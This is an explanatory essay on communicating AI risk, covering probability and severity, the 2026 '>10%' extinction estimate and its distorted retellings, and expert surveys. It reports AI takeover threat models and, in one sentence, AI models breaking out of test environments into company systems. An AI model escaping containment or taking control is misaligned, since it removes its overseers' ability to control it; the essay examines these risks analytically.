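# Communicating AI risks that have several dimensions and extreme possible outcomes

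## Probability, severity and the separate dimensions of a risk

Risk communication is the exchange of information about possible harms among people who study them, people who might suffer them and people who could prevent them. Weather services, doctors and nuclear regulators have long practised it, and psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s on how people respond to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent and difficult subject for risk communication.

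AI could do harm in several different ways. A criminal might use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, a terrorist might use one to help design a pathogen, and a very capable system might escape the control of the company that runs it. Each of these is a *hazard dimension*, a distinct way harm can arise that an assessor can judge separately from the others. The damage within each dimension could range from a nuisance to a catastrophe, though catastrophes are improbable. Yet the public tends to hear about these risks through a *headline figure*, a single number or grade offered as the summary of a whole risk. One familiar kind is "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

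Judging how much such a figure can convey requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from engineers and psychologists who were thinking about reactors, dams and medicines.

### Hazard, probability and severity

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick (1981) separated hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard because it is a source of danger. The risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than on the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the liner is a safeguard. To describe a risk, an analyst has to say what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick wrote this description as a list of "triplets", each made up of a scenario, its probability and the size of its damage, or *severity*. Without the probabilities, the list describes only the hazard.

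A *probability distribution* is a full set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An analyst can get the probabilities for a car crash or a house fire by counting past cases. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so its probabilities have to mean something else. Kaplan and Garrick treated a probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge and defined the scale with a lottery basket. If the basket holds 1,000 well-mixed, numbered coupons, a person who gives a disaster a probability of one in a thousand is exactly as confident of it as of drawing one particular coupon blindfolded. Two careful people with different information can therefore give different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake.

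### A hazard whose worst outcome is rare

A forecast gives a hypothetical hazard a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody in the coming year, a 9 per cent chance of killing 100 people, a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 10 million.

| Deaths | Probability | Probability of this many deaths or more | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 0 |
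| 100 | 9% | 10% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1% | 90 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

We can picture 1,000 equally likely versions of the year, ordered from mildest to worst. Nobody dies in 900 of them, 100 people die in each of the next 90, 10,000 die in each of the next nine, and 10 million die in the last one.

The *median* is the value in the middle of the line, and here it is 0. Forecasters often give the median as their *central estimate*, and it is a good guess at what next year will look like. The *mean*, also called the expected value, is the total number of deaths across all the versions divided by the number of versions. It comes to 10,099. The one catastrophic version contributes 10,000 of that, or 99 per cent. The mean is close to the 10,000-death outcome only by coincidence, since that outcome contributes just 90. An improbable outcome at the extreme end of the range, like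 the catastrophic one here, is a *tail outcome*, and a risk is *heavy-tailed* if its rare extremes contribute a large share of the expected harm.

A forecaster who thinks the median gives too little information might add a *percentile range*. The 5th percentile is the value 5 per cent of the way along the line and the 95th is the value 95 per cent of the way along, so the range between them covers the middle 90 per cent of the possibilities. Here that range is 0 to 100 deaths, and the range from the 1st percentile to the 99th is the same. Both statistics in "median 0, range 0 to 100" are correct, but a reader who sees only them won't learn that 10 million deaths are possible.

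Suppose a second forecaster thinks the catastrophe is twice as likely, with two chances in a thousand instead of one, and lowers the probability of a year without deaths to match. The mean rises to 20,099, but the median stays at 0 and the range stays at 0 to 100. If the two forecasters published only the median and range, their summaries would be identical even though they differ by 10,000 expected deaths a year. They disagree about the probability of the catastrophe, which is the hardest number to check. It would take a long time to settle the disagreement from experience. If the original probabilities held every year, and each year were independent of the last, a century of records would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no ten-million-death year. The expected average over such a century would be about 99 deaths a year.

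The third column of the table deals with this problem by using a *severity threshold*, a stated size of harm such as 10,000 deaths. The forecaster gives the probability of reaching or passing it. Kaplan and Garrick calculated such probabilities by arranging the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities from the worst one. For the invented hazard, this gives 0.1 per cent for 10 million deaths and 1 per cent (0.1 plus 0.9) for 10,000 or more. Plotted against severity, these sums form a falling line, which they called the risk curve. Engineers who draw it for deaths call it an FN curve, and the nuclear industry began using it in the 1960s, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook. A single threshold can also mislead. "A 1 per cent chance of at least 10,000 deaths" is true of the invented hazard, but it could also be true of one that could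 never kill more than 10,000, so a second, higher threshold is needed to distinguish them.

Opinions differ on how much weight the mean deserves. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent small accident. They held that the risk is the whole curve, not its average, and asked for a family of curves because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities. TU Delft keeps the expected value as its main definition, but warns that a reader cannot tell from it whether the risk comes from many small events or a few enormous ones. Keeping the average seems reasonable, since someone comparing the cost of two dikes needs it. But it gives little help to someone trying to picture what might happen, as the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein (1980) illustrated in *Facts vs. Fears* with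 a statistic about air travel. Each takeoff or landing in an airliner cuts a passenger's life expectancy by 15 minutes on average, but nearly all passengers lose nothing and a very few lose decades.

### Two hazards and their sum

A hypothetical district has two hazards. Each year, a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance of a gas release that would kill 1,000 people downwind within the hour. Arsenic in the private wells of outlying farms kills ten people a year, through cancers that take decades to develop. Expected deaths are ten a year from each hazard, or 20 in total.

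Hardly anyone who lives there can use the 20. TU Delft divides a risk into three parts, which helps to show why. These are the *hazard* (a dangerous event or substance), the *exposure* (the people and property in its path) and their *vulnerability* (how badly it harms them). The works threatens a crowded suburb, where a better valve, a siren and a room people can seal would protect them. None of these would help the scattered households with arsenic in their wells, who need a water test and a filter. The total can also hide changes in the risks. If the works closed and the wells became twice as deadly, it would still be 20, but people would need different precautions.

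A health ministry deciding how to divide money among districts might want exactly this sum, at least as a start. But the farmer and the suburban parent have different questions, which the sum doesn't answer. A *composite score*, a single score calculated from the ratings of several dimensions, has the same problem. The alternative is a *risk profile*, which gives each hazard dimension its own rating or probability.

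Kaplan and Garrick also allowed for a single hazard causing several kinds of damage. They reproduced a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles, with the number of people exposed on one axis and the radiation dose on the other. The chance that at least one person would receive the smallest dose listed was about 12 in a million. The chance that 1,000 or more people would each receive at least 1,000 times that dose was about 2.6 in a million. The table shows the two kinds of severity separately, but it has more than 40 cells to read.

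Listing the parts of a risk separately also affects how readers judge them. Slovic and his co-authors described an experiment in which students looked at a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures each branch caused. Some students saw a diagram with half the branches missing. To account for the missing branches, one of these groups should have raised its estimate for "all other problems" from about 8 per cent to about 47, but it only doubled it. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged the same set of faults to cause about 30 per cent more of the failures. The same difficulty applies to any list of hazards, so the choice to divide AI risk into four dimensions, or nine, influences how much weight each receives. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy for incomplete lists was to add an "other"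 row with its own probability, but the car experiment suggests that readers may give that row too little weight.

People also do not always treat options with the same total risk as equal. Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* describes a study of choices about an imaginary disease with two strains. Most people preferred a vaccine that gave complete protection against one strain to one that gave 50 per cent protection against both, although the overall chance of falling ill was the same. This is a *format effect*, a difference in what people understand, feel or choose caused by how the same information is presented.

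### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues studied what people mean by "risky". For *Rating the Risks*, they asked experts and several groups of lay people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to motorcycles. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the researchers thought the experts saw risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts ranked it far lower.

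Fischhoff (2019) recalled in *Scientific American* that strong opponents of nuclear power agreed with experts that it killed very few people in a typical year, but differed from them about how many it could kill in a very bad year. In the *Rating the Risks* study, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and over 25 per cent expected at least 100,000. The experts were rating something near the middle of the distribution of possible death tolls, while the public was rating the tail.

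Whether the public was right about the worst possible outcomes is a separate question. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's official assessment at the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, far fewer than 100,000, and put the odds against it happening in the next year at about two million to one. Slovic and colleagues reported that a review committee later said it was certain the assessment's margins of error were too narrow, so the official figure was an unreliable standard for judging the public's estimates.

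Disaster potential explained people's ratings of nuclear power well but their ratings of most of the other 29 items poorly, so the researchers also asked people to rate each item on nine qualities. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the nine, which include whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Ratings on many of these qualities rose and fell together, and two underlying factors accounted for most of the pattern. *Dread* is high for a hazard that people fear and see as uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. *Unfamiliarity*, which psychologists often label "unknown risk", is high for a hazard that seems new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. For the students and the League members, dread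 and deadliness, together with the death estimates for normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

These factors are qualities of a hazard as people see it, whereas hazard dimensions are separate routes to harm. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the exercise online with 382 people and a list that included newer worries such as fake news. They found the same two factors in the averaged ratings but only modest support for them in the ratings of individuals. "The public dreads it" may therefore describe the average well without describing a particular person's view. All of this research measured perceived risk and did not test whether people understood a forecast.

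### Informing and persuading

People communicate about risks for different reasons. They may want the audience to understand the evidence accurately, including its gaps, and to be appropriately concerned, neither panicked nor indifferent. Other aims are good decisions, trust in the people who give the information, and mobilisation, which means getting people to act or to support action. Reviews of the field make similar distinctions. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, sorted the effects of a message into those on thinking, emotion, trust, and behaviour or decisions. Fischhoff and Davis (2014), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, started from the decision the audience faces, because someone wondering whether to evacuate before a hurricane needs different information from a patient choosing between treatments.

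The same presentation of a risk can sometimes both motivate people and help them understand it. A fatal accident occurs about once in every 3.5 million car trips, so a driver may reasonably feel that wearing a seat belt on any one trip is not worth the bother. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is about 1 per cent and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33 per cent. In a pilot study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip. Both presentations were accurate. The study measured only attitudes, so it did not show whether people wore seat belts more often.

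In other cases a format that serves one aim harms another. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who defends a nuclear waste store by going through each way radioactivity might leak and showing that it is improbable. The account is complete and honest, but it may leave listeners more frightened because they had never realised that so much could go wrong. A format can also affect different parts of understanding differently. Fischhoff gave people one of two leaflets about the same unnamed drug, one written for doctors and the other for patients. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought that the drug multiplied the risk of death from blood clots by 5.1, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought that it multiplied the risk by 2.5. But readers of the patients' leaflet put the overall death rate at 1 in 40,000, compared with 1 in 2,000 among readers of the doctors' leaflet. A researcher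 who had asked only one of the two questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which leaflet was more alarming.

Informing people means trying to bring their beliefs in line with the evidence, whatever they then decide. Persuading them means aiming at a particular belief or action. The two aims mix easily. For example, *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations that work on existential risk, calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal and suggests informing them in order to steer them towards certain careers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their stated probability of an AI existential catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 12 among those who had known only a little about the subject.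 Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. These figures measure changes in belief, and could measure improved understanding only if somebody knew the right answer.

The British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons shows how mixing assessment with advocacy can do damage. Van der Bles and colleagues report that intelligence officials had set out to give a dispassionate assessment, while the government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy. The official inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that warnings about the limits of the intelligence, present in the secret assessments, were missing from the published version or too faint. This made the case for war more convincing while giving readers a less accurate idea of what was known.

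## The ten per cent statement of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. He accused both companies of racing towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he did not give a probability.

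Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied in public. He leads its work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. In his post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A second Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that Marks said he was speaking for himself and not for the company.

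Two days after the resignation, Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views. The individual post with the "kill us all" sentence had 24.1 million in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) printed. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. None of this coverage measured what readers understood or how worried they became.

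People in the industry had been exchanging such estimates for years under the name p(doom). Citing a 2023 *New York Times* article, L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. It credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term.

### What the figure leaves open

Hubinger named an event (the death of every human) and a period (ten years), which made the sentence more specific than many statements of p(doom). It is a single point at the far end of the risk curve described earlier, at about eight billion deaths, and doesn't include the probability of AI killing a thousand people, or a million. "More than 10 per cent" also has no upper limit, so someone who thought the chance was 11 per cent could have written it, as could someone who thought it was 90.

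Other people's numbers often refer to different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, pointed out that "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The choice of definition can change the estimate a great deal. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher gave two figures that could each be called their p(doom), a 25 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85 per cent chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then.

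The deadline attached to an estimate matters as much. Justin Helps, who makes educational videos, told Shapira in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover* that his p(doom) was 5 per cent by 2040 and 70 per cent by 2100. A journalist could accurately quote the first figure to reassure readers or the second to frighten them.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, without giving a number, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what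 happens on Earth, and people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but a takeover that killed nobody would still count.

Christiano said he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability, so any figure would be somebody's opinion. His own was "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is a *conditional forecast*, a probability that assumes something else happens. He hoped the actual probability was much lower, because he did not expect the world to take the fastest path, but he thought the risk remained exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

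Hubinger also didn't say in his original post how AI might lead to catastrophe. In a follow-up, which Gaydio quoted, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. His estimate therefore belongs to the loss-of-control dimension. Someone whose p(doom) came mainly from engineered pathogens might also say 10 per cent, but would want different precautions.

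A percentage also doesn't show how firmly its author holds it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the lectures are named, has given 10 to 20 per cent, but he also told CNN, in remarks Scribner quoted, that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The economist Noah Smith raised his p(doom) tenfold between two appearances on the same podcast, the second of which was Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*.

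The table lists several of the statements and the details given with them. Two come from video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation, as reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade recruited the speakers through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

| Speaker | Event | By when | Assumption about policy | Probability |
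|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None stated | "Could" |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | None stated | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None quoted | None quoted | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | No separate date | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% |
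| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | About 50% |

### How the figure changed in retelling

Coxon's "end of the decade" means around 2030 and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but the two phrases are easy to confuse. Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter essay attacking the estimate, but a few lines later described the estimate as a greater than 10 per cent chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) used "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in the article itself.

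The change is larger than it looks. If the yearly risk were constant, which Hubinger never claimed, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean a chance of about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. A 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 per cent over the ten years.

Some outlets got the speaker wrong. L'Express attributed the estimate of 10 per cent within ten years to Coxon, who had offered no percentage. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, had both the wrong speaker and the wrong date in its headline, although its bullet points attributed the number to Hubinger and gave the period as a decade. Briefly's *Shut It Down* named Hubinger but called him a former employee. That matters to a reader deciding how much to trust him, because a current employee who contradicts his company's interests is in a different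 position from one who has left.

Some coverage also changed the statement's qualifying words. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than", and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards". The addition put a condition on an estimate that had none stated, and made it more comforting by implying that proper safeguards would remove the danger. Red Hot Cyber reported Hubinger as predicting that "the percentage will exceed 10%" within the decade, as if the risk were lower now and would rise past 10 per cent later. Plenty of coverage was accurate. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, for example, explained that the estimate was Hubinger's own and that Anthropic had not officially adopted it.

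Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", but others have listed his estimate as a probability of extinction. Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) included the same range in a list of estimates introduced as extinction risk, though it also warned that people define doom differently. Going really badly presumably includes extinction, but it could also include a lasting dictatorship or a terrible pandemic. If so, his estimate for extinction alone would be at most 25 per cent and could be far lower.

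Christiano's estimates in November were also misrepresented, although he had worded them carefully. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a world-ending takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given the coin-flip odds for the fastest path of development, not for a one-year period. His estimate for one year, which Wilkins also quoted, was "maybe 20 percent" that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Rob Wiblin, a sympathetic listener, loosened the condition too. Introducing the published lectures, he described a risk of perhaps 50 per cent "if we don't take significant additional precautions", but failing to add precautions is not the same as building AI in the fastest way possible. He then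 spoke of driving the risk down from 50 per cent, without stating any condition.

### Median, mean and share in the AI Impacts survey

A survey can show whether Hubinger's view is unusual among AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016, and in September 2026 it published the fourth round, based on answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

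In the survey's general question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The writer Richard Hanania reported quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 per cent (the values that divide the ordered answers into four equal groups), with some answers as high as 100 per cent.

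These figures support at least three headlines: "Typical AI researcher sees a 10 per cent risk", "AI researchers put the risk at 18 per cent on average" and "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent risk". A smaller example shows why they differ. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 1, 10, 25 and 54 per cent. The median is 10, the mean is 18, and three of the five say at least 10. If the most worried researcher moves from 54 to 99, the mean rises to 27 and the other two statistics don't change. If the researcher in the middle moves from 10 to 9, the mean hardly changes, but the share saying "at least 10" falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

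A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, while the share depends on which side of a chosen threshold each answer falls. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. All three headlines also leave out the least worried quarter of the sample, whose answers would justify a fourth headline: "One in four AI researchers puts the risk at 1 per cent or less".

The spread in this survey shows how much researchers' opinions differ. The upper quartile, 25 per cent, is the opinion of a fairly worried researcher, whereas the ten-million-death year in the earlier table is a bad scenario within a single forecast.

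The choice of statistic even affects the apparent trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the same question in the 2023 round. From 2023 to 2024, the median doubled while the mean rose by about two percentage points. If many people answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, a modest shift in opinion could produce that doubling.

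News coverage of the 2023 round shows how the numbers can be misreported. Gizmodo wrote that, according to top researchers, AI had a 5 per cent chance of escaping human control and killing everyone. It presented the median of widely scattered guesses as a finding and left disempowerment out of the outcome being estimated. IFLScience called the 5 per cent the mean, but the mean was three times as high.

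Answers also varied with the wording of the question. Nolan reports that in the 2022 round the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause was humans losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Chance may explain the difference, but it resembles the result of the experiment on cars that fail to start, in which people gave more weight to causes that the diagram listed explicitly. The 2024 respondents were similarly inconsistent about dates. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098.

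According to Portfolio, the survey team also thinks that its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew its list. A low response rate does not necessarily bias a result, and Korzekwa and co-authors found in the 2023 round that most groups they checked had responded at similar rates. Still, the result depends greatly on who is asked. Before the Harvard event described earlier, the audience's median answer to a very similar question was around 50 per cent.

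### The objection that the numbers have no method

All of this might be tolerable if someone could tell which answers were nearly right, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* first appeared in 2024, and they republished it with a new preface in 2026 because p(doom) had become so prominent. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

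The forecaster might reason from past cases. A car insurer looks at drivers like the customer, a group that statisticians call a *reference class*, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20 per cent or so. An analyst of international politics has looser comparisons. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

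The forecaster might instead reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity because the system is purely physical and they can combine its laws with past observations. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and superintelligent software will behave. That leaves personal judgement, and the two authors see no reason to think forecasters have evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

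They conclude from this that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "a forecaster said 10 per cent" is not one. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would burden particular companies and users to guard against a speculative danger. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty, and they support quantitative forecasting in general. Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. They wrote their preface mainly for policymakers, and want them to recognise that these percentages, unlike almost all the others policymakers see, do not come from a validated method.

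For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability measures someone's state of knowledge, so Hubinger's statement is meaningful as a report of how confident he is. But it gives other people no reason to be equally confident. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that journalists and the public hear "10%" from an alignment science lead and assume it is an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting such events. The argument applies equally to reassuring numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 per cent, and he has no validated method either.

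The economist and columnist Tim Harford has a different worry, about how p(doom) estimates affect discussion. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that the "ritual exchange" of these estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI or preventing its harms. He recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie each one to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is little use if the prediction is that everyone will die, though Harford sees some promise in panel forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can check. He also describes a computer manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them, because they had not asked whether people would want that power in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and games consoles.

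### The case for stating a number

The alternative to a number is usually a word, and the same word can cover very different probabilities. Coxon's "could" is true whether the chance is one in a thousand or nine in ten. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has put the probability of doom at about 99.9 per cent, could both sign a statement that AI poses "a risk" of extinction, but their numbers show that they disagree about nearly everything important. In an example from Harford's own column, a forecaster who says that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" sounds authoritative and can never be wrong. Hubinger's post, by contrast, gave critics a definite claim, which they attacked within days.

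A number can also prompt the questions that Harford wants people to ask. Once Christiano had said "coin flip", he had to say what would happen and under which policies, and listeners could ask what would lower the figure. This works only if people repeat the conditions along with the number. Those who retold his lecture often left the conditions out, but they would have been no more likely to include them if he had said "high risk".

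The most important reply concerns the stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does not regard himself as an expert on AI risk and is unsure how worried to be, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) he passes on a calculation about whether mathematicians should work on the problem. Over eight billion people are alive, so if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. For a decision like this, it may hardly matter whether the true risk is 5 per cent or 20. A reader commenting on Hanania's article similarly argued that a sensible government would try to reduce the chance by several orders of magnitude whether it was 2 or 17 per cent.

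Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this is that enormous stakes can make any invented probability look important. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, people would rightly ask for evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, since there are no aliens to study. AI models, however, have already broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems, as Marks pointed out in his posts. Those incidents are a reason to take the possibility of extinction more seriously than an alien landing, though they don't yield a probability for it.

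The calculation has a weakness for very low estimates of the risk. If the risk is less than 0.01 per cent, as LeCun thinks, nobody can reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. Imprecision between 2 and 17 per cent may be harmless, but some experts' estimates are well below that range, where the case for costly measures depends on the number. Most of the AI Impacts respondents gave higher estimates than LeCun's. Their lower quartile was 1 per cent, a hundred times his ceiling, and a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone would be an extraordinary risk for a government to ignore.

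A second commenter on Hanania's article raised another reason to treat low estimates with care. Some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI in time. A minister who took their low estimates as proof that regulation was unnecessary would be misreading them, and the percentages alone would not reveal the mistake.

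## A 2026 expert survey that rated 24 AI risks separately

A p(doom) estimate gives a single probability for one event, combining all the routes that might lead to it. In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists that covered 24 risks separately, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, the specialists gave a probability for every level of harm from negligible to catastrophic. The resulting risk profile is much more detailed than the AI Impacts survey could offer with its single question about extinction or disempowerment. The 2026 survey measured expert beliefs and did not test public understanding.

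### Three anonymous rounds

The researchers used the Delphi method, which consults a panel several times without letting its members meet. In each round, members answer the questions and can explain their answers. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous explanations, and members may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from understanding a question differently, but real disagreements usually remain. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, panellists could read comments from one colleague who doubted that any present tool could form goals and from another who thought a catastrophe remained possible even with precautions.

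The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. Someone who put 20 points on "catastrophic" gave a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. The researchers then averaged the points.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so no probability comes from all 272 of them. The panel included 163 experts on the lack of transparency in AI systems and 120 on dangerous capabilities, but only 34 on environmental harm.

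Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel's estimates may be too high. Some panellists volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The researchers add that their results broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose test that would count an estimate of 2 per cent as agreeing with one of 20 per cent.

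### What counted as a catastrophe

The five levels had to cover ten kinds of harm, so the researchers gave panellists a *rubric*, a table describing what each level means for each kind. Four of its ten columns appear here, shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained breach of basic data at most | Slight irregularities at most |
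| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Authoritarian takeover |
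| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the survey, says that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk could therefore be rated catastrophic without killing anybody. One panellist thought it would be extremely hard to keep the damage from biased AI models below $20 billion a year with modest precautions. If added up over five years, damage of $20 billion a year from unfair decisions about loans and jobs would reach $100 billion, the catastrophic level.

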